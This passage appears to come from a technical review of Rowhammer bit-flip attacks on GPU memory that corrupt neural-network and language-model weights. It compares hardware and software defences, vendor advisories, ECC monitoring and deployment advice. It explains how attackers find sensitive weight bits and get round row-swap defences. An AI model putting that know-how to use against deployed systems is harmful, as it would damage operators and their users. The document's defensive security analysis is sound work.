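
Woo, Saileshwar and Nair (2022), in *Scalable and Secure Row-Swap*, found that the swaps themselves cause such activations. When a row that has already moved becomes busy again, the controller puts it back before swapping it with a new partner, which opens the row's original place. With up to 1,700 swaps in a window, even one or two extra openings per swap add up to a large part of the 4,800, at a place the attacker knows. The attacker needs luck only for the rest. They calculate that this attack, called Juggernaut, breaks Randomized Row-Swap in about four hours.

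The same paper proposes Secure Row-Swap, which avoids the extra activations. A version that also detects attacks can swap rows less often and, by the paper's calculations, would resist attack for more than two years.

AQUA moves a busy row to a dedicated quarantine area instead of a random location. SHADOW shuffles rows within a subarray inside the memory chip, during the pauses that Refresh Management commands provide, so the controller doesn't have to copy data over the memory bus.

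| Scheme | Where the busy row goes | Claimed time to a successful attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized Row-Swap | Random row in the same bank | Several years; about 4 hours with Juggernaut | 0.4% slowdown at a threshold of 4,800 |
| Secure Row-Swap, version with detection | Random row in the same bank | More than 2 years | 0.7% slowdown at a threshold of 1,200; 3.3 times less storage than Randomized Row-Swap |
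| AQUA | Quarantine area | Doesn't depend on luck | Under 1% slowdown at a threshold of 1,000 |
| SHADOW | Random row in the same subarray | 894 days at a threshold of 4,000, according to the DNN-Defender paper | 0.6% of chip area |

All the slowdown figures come from simulations, and they rise steeply as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 128, the average slowdown is 15% for AQUA and 60% for Secure Row-Swap.

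These designs are for main memory, but they would work better at today's GPU thresholds than those figures suggest. One-sixth of the A6000's threshold of 12,300 activations is 2,050, and at most about 240 rows per bank could reach that count in a 23-millisecond window. A large language model reads each weight about once per token, so its own rows would hardly ever need to move. However, the GPU's controller would have to support the scheme, and owners can't add that support themselves.

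### Moving the weights: DNN-Defender

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *DNN-Defender*, move the victim row instead of the aggressor, and only if it holds weights that matter.

The defender finds those weights by running the attacker's search on a copy of the model. The search uses gradients, which estimate how much the model's error would rise if a given bit changed. It flips the most harmful bit it finds, recalculates the gradients and repeats until the model is only guessing. The defender records the flipped bits, restores the model and searches again, skipping the bits already recorded. The rows containing the recorded bits become the target rows.

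The memory then moves the target rows by copying one row to another inside the chip. It opens the source row, which fills the row buffer, and then opens the destination row before the buffer is cleared, so the buffer overwrites the destination. This takes less than 100 nanoseconds and sends nothing over the memory bus, but both rows must be in the same subarray. Suppose a target row holds weights W, a randomly chosen row holds X, and a less important row nearby holds Y. One reserved row serves as temporary storage.

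| Step | Reserved row | Target row's old place | Random row's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | unused | W | X |
| 1. Copy the random row to the reserved row | X | W | X |
| 2. Copy the target row to the random row's place | X | W | W |
| 3. Copy the reserved row to the target's old place | X | X | W |
| 4. Copy the less important row to the reserved row | Y | X | W |

The last step refreshes Y, because opening a row restores its charge. It also lets the next swap use Y's row as its random row and skip step 1, so every swap after the first takes three copies.

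How many rows can the memory move before a neighbour reaches the threshold? Zhou and colleagues allow 90 nanoseconds per copy, or 270 per swap. With a threshold of 4,800 and 45 nanoseconds per activation, an attacker needs 216 microseconds to flip a bit. The number of swaps that fit into that time is

(4,800 × 45) / 270 = 800.

(In the 2020 tests, 4,800 was the count for each of two rows around the victim, so an attacker would really need about twice as long.)

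But a bank can't serve programs while it is copying rows. If the attacker hammers whenever the bank is free, each round takes 216 microseconds of hammering plus the time for the swaps. The design has no activation counters to detect an attack, so the figures in the table are for constant swapping. The last line is for a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, spread over 16 banks with rows of 8 kibibytes.

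| Protected rows per bank | Time for swaps in each round | Share of the bank's time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 22 microseconds | 9% |
| 800 | 216 microseconds | 50% |
| 53,400 (the whole model) | 14.4 milliseconds | 98.5% |

So the scheme is affordable only if the important weights occupy a small part of the memory.

It's also unclear what moving the rows contributes. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who knows where a target row has gone after every swap and immediately starts hammering its new neighbours. Against such an attacker, the new location gives no protection, and all the protection comes from the fresh charge the row gets when it is copied. An ordinary refresh, which opens the row once, would restore the charge in 45 nanoseconds instead of 270, so the same bank could protect six times as many rows.

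The same assumption explains why the earlier schemes do badly in the paper's comparison. The calculation by Saileshwar and colleagues depends on the attacker being unable to find out where rows have moved.

| ResNet-20, 8-bit weights, CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy after the attack | Flips attempted |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10.90% | 20 |
| Randomized Row-Swap | 75.65% | 342 |
| Secure Row-Swap | 75.92% | 378 |
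| SHADOW | 88.80% | 985 |
| DNN-Defender | 91.71% | 1,150 |

The accuracy before any attack was 91.71%, so DNN-Defender appears to have prevented all the damage. This result follows from the set-up, because the attacker tried to flip 1,150 bits that the defender had already protected, and the simulation treated protected bits as safe. The team simulated the circuits and the computer, did not hammer any memory, and estimated that the design would add 0.02% to the chip's area.

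The tests in which the attacker gives up on the protected bits and searches for others are more informative. For VGG-11, another image classifier, the attacker needed about six times as many further flips when 8,000 bits were protected instead of 2,000. With 24,000 protected bits, the attack did little more damage than random flips. The paper shows similar curves for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

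### Locking the neighbours: DRAM-Locker

Much of the same team (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues) later designed *DRAM-Locker*, which leaves the weights where they are and instead blocks access to the rows beside them. The user decides which data to protect, and the controller stores the addresses of the neighbouring rows in a 56-kilobyte lock table.

1. The controller looks up every read and write in the table.
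2. If the address is locked and the request comes without an unlock command, the controller skips it. The row stays closed, so the request does no damage.
3. If a program legitimately needs the data, the memory exchanges the locked row with an unlocked one, using three copies, and the program reads the data at its new place.
4. After 1,000 further reads and writes, the controller locks the data again.

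The weights themselves stay unlocked because a running model reads them constantly, and every read would require a swap.

This works for a single important row surrounded by rarely used data. But a model's weights usually fill long runs of consecutive rows, so the neighbours of most weight rows are other weight rows, and locking those would block the model's access to its own weights. Only the rows at the edges of the run can stay locked, where they act much like guard rows but can still hold data. The lock table would also have to cover at least two rows on each side to stop Half-Double.

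The paper doesn't explain how the hardware decides which programs may unlock a row. This matters because an attacker who owns the data in a locked row could keep requesting it, and every swap opens the locked row. Juggernaut exploited the same kind of side effect.

Zhou and colleagues simulated how often the copying in a swap goes wrong. In 10,000 trials, no swap failed if all the components were identical, 0.14% failed if they varied by up to 10%, and 9.6% failed if they varied by up to 20%. For their worst case, they therefore assumed that 9.6% of the attacker's attempts would succeed. At that rate, an attacker would need about 208 attempts to make the 20 flips that ruin an unprotected ResNet-20.

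The paper nevertheless lists an unchanged accuracy of 91.71% after 1,150 attempted flips. This can be right only if no swap fails, because about 110 flips would get through at the worst-case failure rate. A bad copy could also corrupt data without an attack. The variation comes from manufacturing, so the same rows would probably fail every time, and a manufacturer could test for them.

The experiments covered ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, again in simulation. DRAM-Locker is also meant to protect page tables, by locking the rows beside them. That is an advantage over moving the weights, which does not stop an attacker who has taken over the page tables. The hardware redirects the attacker's writes to a moved row's new location, as it does all other writes.

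### Shuffling the weights in software: HammerDodger

DNN-Defender and DRAM-Locker need new memory hardware. *HammerDodger*, by Gongye, Luo and colleagues, moves weights with ordinary software and doesn't select any as especially important.

Their method works because the order of a network's channels is arbitrary. Suppose a layer produces two values, *a* and *b*, and the next layer computes 2*a* + 5*b*. If the software swaps the weights that produce *a* with those that produce *b*, and also swaps the 2 and the 5, every weight moves but the result stays the same. A layer with *n* channels can be arranged in *n*! ways. The software shuffles the channels in every hidden layer, along with their normalization parameters, but keeps the order of the network's inputs and final outputs.

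The researchers suggest doing this about once a second. Published attacks needed dozens of seconds to get a chosen row into position, and by then a different weight would occupy the weak cell. The attack would then flip bits at random, which barely affected the accuracy of their 8-bit ResNet-20.

Some random flips still hit sensitive weights, so a monitor runs the network on 20 reference images, one image after each batch of normal work. It compares the raw output scores with those of the undamaged model. If the average difference exceeds a limit, the monitor reloads the weights from disk.

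| Network and images | Weights | Time to shuffle | Time to reload | Loss of speed without reloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 2.4 ms | 26 ms | 0.8% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.47 million | 4.7 ms | 37 ms | 0.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 11.69 million | 14.4 ms | 210 ms | 1.4% |

Gongye and colleagues measured these times on a real workstation, but they made the flips in software. They used 20 sets of harmful flips for each network and tried 4,000 different shuffles. With a strict limit for reloading, all three networks kept nearly their full accuracy. The frequent reloads slowed the ImageNet model by less than 10% and the smaller models by more.

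The method would need faster code for large models. At the rate measured for ResNet-18, shuffling 7 billion weights would take 8.6 seconds, far longer than the one-second interval. An A6000 has enough bandwidth to read and rewrite 7 gigabytes in about 18 milliseconds, so the delay probably comes from the implementation.

### The copying disturbs its neighbours too

DNN-Defender and DRAM-Locker both assume that copying a row inside the chip is harmless to the rows around it. In *PuDHammer*, Yüksel and colleagues tested this on 316 DDR4 chips from four manufacturers. With refresh switched off, they repeatedly copied one row to another and recorded how many copies it took to flip bits in nearby rows. The lowest number that caused a flip was about one-fourteenth of the lowest number for ordinary hammering.

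For a threshold of 4,800, that would mean flips after about 340 copies. This is an extreme case for a defence, because the researchers kept using the same pair of rows and could place the victim row between them, while a defence keeps changing one or both rows. When they combined copying with ordinary hammering in another test, the average number of repetitions needed for a flip fell by a factor of up to 1.34. If the same reduction applied to the timing example, the 800 rows would fall to about 600.

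DNN-Defender also has a weak point that doesn't depend on this effect. The swaps keep returning to the reserved row, which each one opens twice. Suppose a bank has 80 protected rows, ten of them in the same subarray, and that subarray has a single reserved row. A round of swaps takes 238 microseconds, so 269 rounds fit into a 64-millisecond refresh window. The defence would open the reserved row

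10 × 2 × 269 ≈ 5,400 times

before the next regular refresh of its neighbours. By the paper's own assumption, 4,800 activations are enough to flip a bit. A designer could leave the rows beside the reserved row empty, refresh them as well or rotate among several reserved rows. But the example shows that a defence built on copying has to count its own activations along with the attacker's.

### Do the dangerous bits sit in a few rows?

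DNN-Defender and DRAM-Locker are practical only if the weights worth protecting occupy few rows. The networks in the experiments are too small to test this. At one byte each, ResNet-20's 0.27 million weights fill 33 rows of 8 kibibytes. If the 1,150 protected bits are spread evenly, each row holds about 35 of them, so the defence would have to protect every row of the network.

Finding sensitive bits in a large model takes a lot of computation, but attackers have already done it on language models with 8 billion weights. To choose each bit, the search calculates the gradients, tries the most promising bit in each matrix and measures the error after each trial. For a model with 7 billion weights in 224 matrices, and a test set of 128 questions of 100 tokens each, an A6000 working at full speed would need roughly 4.4 minutes per bit. Finding 1,150 bits would take three and a half days, and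 finding 24,000 would take 73 days. An operator with many GPUs could manage that, but would have to repeat the search after fine-tuning the model.

The bigger problem is the number of bits that need protection. An attacker needs only one combination of bits that ruins the model, while the defender has to protect at least one bit in every such combination. Zhou and colleagues protected 24,000 bits in VGG-11 and reported that these made up about 4% of the model. That share seems too high, since VGG-11 normally has millions of weights. But even if the true share were a hundred times smaller and also applied to a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, the average row would contain about 26 such bits, so the defender would again have to protect practically every row. Nobody knows whether the share stays the same in larger models, because the published tests of these defences cover only image classifiers.

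A list based on gradients can also miss the most dangerous numbers. CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, targets the biases and normalization weights that quantized models keep at high precision. Random bit flips in these numbers, made in software, reduced each of ten models to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs. The successful runs needed a median of 24 flips or fewer. Flips spread over all the stored bits reduced the four language models to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs, even with 64 flips.

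Gradient searches usually cover only the 8-bit weights, so a defender who relied on one would leave the normalization parameters unprotected. Shuffling doesn't hide them either. HammerDodger swaps one channel's normalization parameters with another's, so a weak cell that held part of one such parameter will hold part of another after the shuffle, and the attacker can use either. Abumandour and colleagues make this argument against HammerDodger and against ObfusBFA, which also periodically moves a model's parameters. They didn't test either scheme, and they don't discuss HammerDodger's monitor, which would probably notice such large errors and reload the model. But if the reloaded parameters landed on the same weak cells, the attacker could damage them again, and the service would have to keep reloading.

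A defender can easily identify the sensitive numbers from their format, without gradients, and they take up little space. In the four language models, they occupied 142 to 289 pages of 4 KiB each. If each page lay in a row of its own and the rows were spread over 16 banks, DNN-Defender would have to move at most about 19 rows per bank, which would take about 2% of the bank's time. This would stop CoarseHammer if the swapping worked as intended. An attacker who knows the weights could still search for harmful bits among the 8-bit ones, but that is much harder. On simulated memory with one weak cell in a hundred million, three attacks of that kind never reduced any of the six image and audio networks to guessing, while CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs.

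Models with 16-bit weights have no short list of important weights to protect. GPUHammer ruined image classifiers by flipping the top exponent bit of whichever weight was stored in a weak memory cell. A defence that moves rows would therefore have to cover all the weights in such models, as general schemes like Secure Row-Swap and AQUA do.

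## What should an operator switch on, and how would an attack show?

Owners of an existing card can change a few settings, decide who runs code on it and monitor the errors it records. They can't add activation counters or row-moving hardware to it.

### What the vendors advise

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA told customers to enable system-level ECC. According to TechSpot, the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from Volta to Blackwell, as well as Jetson, NVIDIA's line of embedded computers. NVIDIA described the risk only in general terms, saying that it "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

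In a bulletin published on 3 December 2025, AMD writes that ECC on its GDDR6 graphics cards will help because the card will either correct a corruption or report it. With a SECDED code, that is true of one or two flips in a codeword but not of three. The bulletin predates GPUThor and doesn't specify which of the listed cards let their owners enable ECC. The list needs checking, since it includes the Radeon VII and the RX Vega series, which use HBM2, not GDDR6. None of the GPU studies described so far hammered a Radeon card, so there is no measured threshold for any Radeon card.

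NVIDIA issued its second notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. In it, ECC is only one measure among several, and OSG lists the others as follows:

- Turn on the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a GPU can reach, and check that it works.
- Use data-centre products where security matters most.
- Monitor ECC errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows.
- Review who shares each GPU and how their programs are isolated.

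OSG adds that a new driver alone won't fully fix the problem. NVIDIA says the IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route from the GPU to the host computer. It can't be relied on to block it completely, because Lin and colleagues took over a host after a triple flip even with the IOMMU on.

CyberInsider (2026) reports that the researchers told NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division about GPUThor on 29 April. For almost four months before the change, those companies knew that ECC could fail, while smaller operators had only the 2025 advice.

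The researchers go further than NVIDIA on sharing, recommending that operators avoid it between customers altogether and restrict untrusted GPU programs, according to The Hacker News. Their advice fits the evidence better for GDDR6 cards, because a customer who shares an A6000 can crash everyone else's work with a double flip, and no setting on the card prevents that. But providers share cards because few customers keep a whole one busy, so following the advice reduces their income. OSG sensibly suggests starting with the shared machines, those with GDDR6 cards and those where users can run any GPU program.

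### What a card records

With ECC on, an NVIDIA card counts the errors it corrects. Lin and colleagues needed 178 milliseconds to query this counter, so a monitoring program could check it every minute. On their A6000 with ECC off, GPUThor caused about 1,500 flips an hour with the most effective test data. If ECC repaired flips at the same rate, the counter would rise by about 25 a minute.

The driver also writes numbered messages, called XIDs, to the system log. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* explains the ones that concern memory.

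| XID | Meaning | Relevance to Rowhammer |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Uncorrectable ECC error | Could be a double flip |
| 171 or 172 | The error was in DRAM (171) or in the processor's own SRAM (172) | 172 points to another cause, since Rowhammer affects DRAM |
| 94 | The card confined the error to the affected programs | Other customers' programs keep running |
| 95 | The card failed to confine the error | All programs may be affected, and the card needs a reset |
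| 63 or 64 | The card recorded a row for replacement (63) or failed to (64) | Repeated entries may mean that someone is hammering |
| 160 | The card marked a memory channel or part of its cache for repair | Several uncorrectable errors in one bank can lead to this |

An operator can also see how many banks still have all eight spare rows and how many are running low. In one of NVIDIA's examples, 635 of 640 banks have all eight, three have seven and two have one. Two nearly exhausted banks on an otherwise healthy card would be consistent with an attacker hammering one bank at a time.

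A memory bank with a broken circuit can produce the same pattern of errors, though. The operator can distinguish the two by recording the error counts at the start and end of every rental, which adds very little overhead. If the errors stay with the card when its users change, the hardware is probably failing, but if they follow one customer from card to card, that customer is probably hammering.

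In NVIDIA's examples, log messages 94 and 95 include a process number, but it may not identify the attacker. The process that hits the error is the one that read the damaged data, which may be the victim's model.

### Where the records fall short

The corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops, according to Lin and colleagues. At 1,500 errors an hour, the counter would reach 3,000 in two hours. An operator who checks it once a day would still see a suspiciously high count, but couldn't tell whether the hammering had lasted two hours or twenty. An alarm should therefore respond to the first unusual rise, not to a daily total.

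It is harder to establish what counts as unusual, since OSG's summary gives no number. The card doesn't record which bits it corrected, so 3,000 corrections could come from 3,000 weak cells or from one worn cell that a program keeps reading. The driver does log the location of uncorrectable errors.

Silent corruption leaves the least evidence. The A6000 logged its triple bit flip as an ordinary repair and replaced no memory row, so an operator would see only one more corrected error. The operator has the best chance of catching such an attack while the attacker is searching for weak cells, because the search takes days and produces corrected errors.

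The attacker can read the same counter. Hiding it from ordinary users wouldn't be enough, because timing a program also reveals the repairs.

An attacker who takes over the host can change its logs. NVIDIA's server products can also report ECC statistics and replaced rows through a separate management controller. An operator who collects the data that way and stores it on another machine is more likely to keep a record that the attacker can't rewrite. None of this helps with ECC off, because the card then has no check bits for detecting errors.

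### Taking weak memory out of use

Copy-on-Flip, a software defence proposed for ordinary servers in 2023, treats a corrected error as a warning. The operating system copies the data from the affected memory page to another page and stops using the affected one. An attacker who searches for weak cells one at a time therefore loses each cell as soon as they find it and can't later combine it with a second.

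Retiring pages with weak cells would take the most memory from the GPUs that need this defence most. At the bit-flip density GPUThor reached on an A6000, about 35% of 4-kibibyte pages and practically all of the 2-mebibyte pages that NVIDIA's driver normally uses would contain at least one weak cell, if the cells were scattered at random. A determined attacker could make the system retire most of the card's memory.

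NVIDIA's own mechanism replaces rows, though cards older than the Ampere generation retire whole pages instead, up to 64 of them. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* mentions replacing rows for correctable errors too, but a card can undo such a replacement when it needs the spare row for an uncorrectable error. Lin and colleagues, however, report that only uncorrectable errors trigger replacement, so in their attack the card kept using rows in which it had corrected single flips.

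Some Blackwell products can replace an entire memory channel as well as single rows. NVIDIA's *RAS Repair* explains that once a card has replaced two rows in a bank, it responds to the next uncorrectable error there by trying to swap the whole channel for a spare. The swap takes effect after a reboot. Lin and colleagues expect this to slow down an attack that uses double flips, but not to stop it.

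When a card runs out of spare rows, an operator could easily send it back without asking why. If a customer was hammering its memory, the replacement would soon fail too.

### Containing the error and restoring the model

After an uncorrectable error on an A100, H100 or similar data-centre card, the driver normally ends only the affected programs and marks the damaged page as unusable. New programs can start without a reset (NVIDIA, 2022). At the next scheduled reset, the card replaces the faulty row and the page becomes available again. In rare cases containment fails, and the error may affect everything on the card.

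The current version of NVIDIA's *Error Containment* could mislead owners of workstation cards into thinking they have this feature too. It states that GPUs of the Ampere generation and later don't need a reset after a memory error. The 2022 version limited this to "100-class" GPUs such as the A100, which excludes the A6000, an Ampere workstation card.

Even with containment, the model that encountered the error stops, and the operator has to reload its weights. Copying 44 GB of weights from main memory would take just under four seconds at 12 GB a second, the rate a Quadro P5000 reached.

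But the copy has to be trustworthy. If the attacker may have gained access to the host, the operator should rebuild it first, then fetch the weights from storage that the host can read but not change. Checking the weights against a checksum kept elsewhere would reveal any alteration.

The same comparison can catch silent corruption while a model is running. An A6000 can read 44 GB in about 57 milliseconds at full bandwidth, so a check every minute would take around 0.1% of its time, if computing the checksum is no slower than reading the data. The check would miss an attack like the one in which GPUBreach altered NVIDIA's matrix library rather than the weights. A few test questions with known answers would also detect such an attack, provided the damage affects those answers.

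An operator can also move the model to another GPU. This helps if the attacker was another customer on the old card, but not if the hostile code is part of the model's own job, such as a tampered library, because that code moves too. If the new card has a row replacement pending, NVIDIA recommends resetting it before moving a running virtual machine onto it.

### Four deployments

The table applies the advice to four common cases. In each, the realistic attacker is someone who could run code on the machine.

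| Deployment | Realistic attacker | Available settings | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of HBM cards with one tenant | Tampered library or stolen employee account | ECC and IOMMU on; alerts for errors | Almost no memory or speed | Code inside the model's own job; untested newer HBM |
| Shared A6000 with GDDR6 | Any paying customer | ECC and IOMMU on; one customer at a time | 3 of 48 GB; 3% to 10% of speed; idle time | Host takeover after a triple flip; spare rows used up |
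| Consumer card without an ECC setting | Malicious program on the owner's computer | IOMMU on; no untrusted GPU programs | Little | Single flips go uncorrected and unrecorded |
| Embedded device | Third-party app | ECC if the module supports it; only approved software | Not measured | Attacks from the ordinary processor; little monitoring |

Rowhammer shouldn't be the operator's first worry for the HBM cluster. Nobody has flipped a bit in an HBM card from a GPU program, and an intruder with an employee's account could probably copy or replace the weights directly. Keeping ECC on and collecting the error records is still worthwhile, because both add little overhead and also catch ordinary faults.

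The settings matter most on the shared A6000, but they are not enough to protect it. Besides renting the card to one customer at a time, the provider should reset it and check the host between rentals, because a customer who gained control of the host could wait there for the next customer.

Some consumer cards, such as the RTX 4090, have an ECC switch. The newer RTX 5090 didn't have one when Notebookcheck examined NVIDIA's documentation, which mentions only a cyclic redundancy check. That check catches errors that occur as data move between the memory and the processor, but not a bit that flipped in its cell beforehand, because the data are already wrong when they leave the chip. However, a malicious program on a home computer has easier options than Rowhammer, since it can usually read and change the owner's files, including downloaded models.

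Embedded computers differ from the other three because the processor and the GPU typically share the same memory. A program with no access to the GPU might therefore be able to hammer the rows around a model's weights. There seem to be no published tests on Jetson modules, but the modules use low-power memory like that in phones, and TRRespass reported bit flips on 5 of 13 phones. A device in a vehicle or a factory may also run for months without anyone reading its error log.

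### Has anyone used this outside a laboratory?

There seems to be no public report of a Rowhammer attack on a GPU outside research. TechSpot wrote in July 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting the weakness, and OSG's summary of the August 2026 notice mentions no victims.

That is somewhat reassuring, but real attacks could easily have gone unnoticed. Cards with ECC off record no memory errors, and an uncorrectable error caused by hammering looks like a hardware fault unless someone investigates. The attack has also become easier to copy because the GPUBreach code is public. The Next Web reported that the GPUThor code would follow on 15 November 2026.
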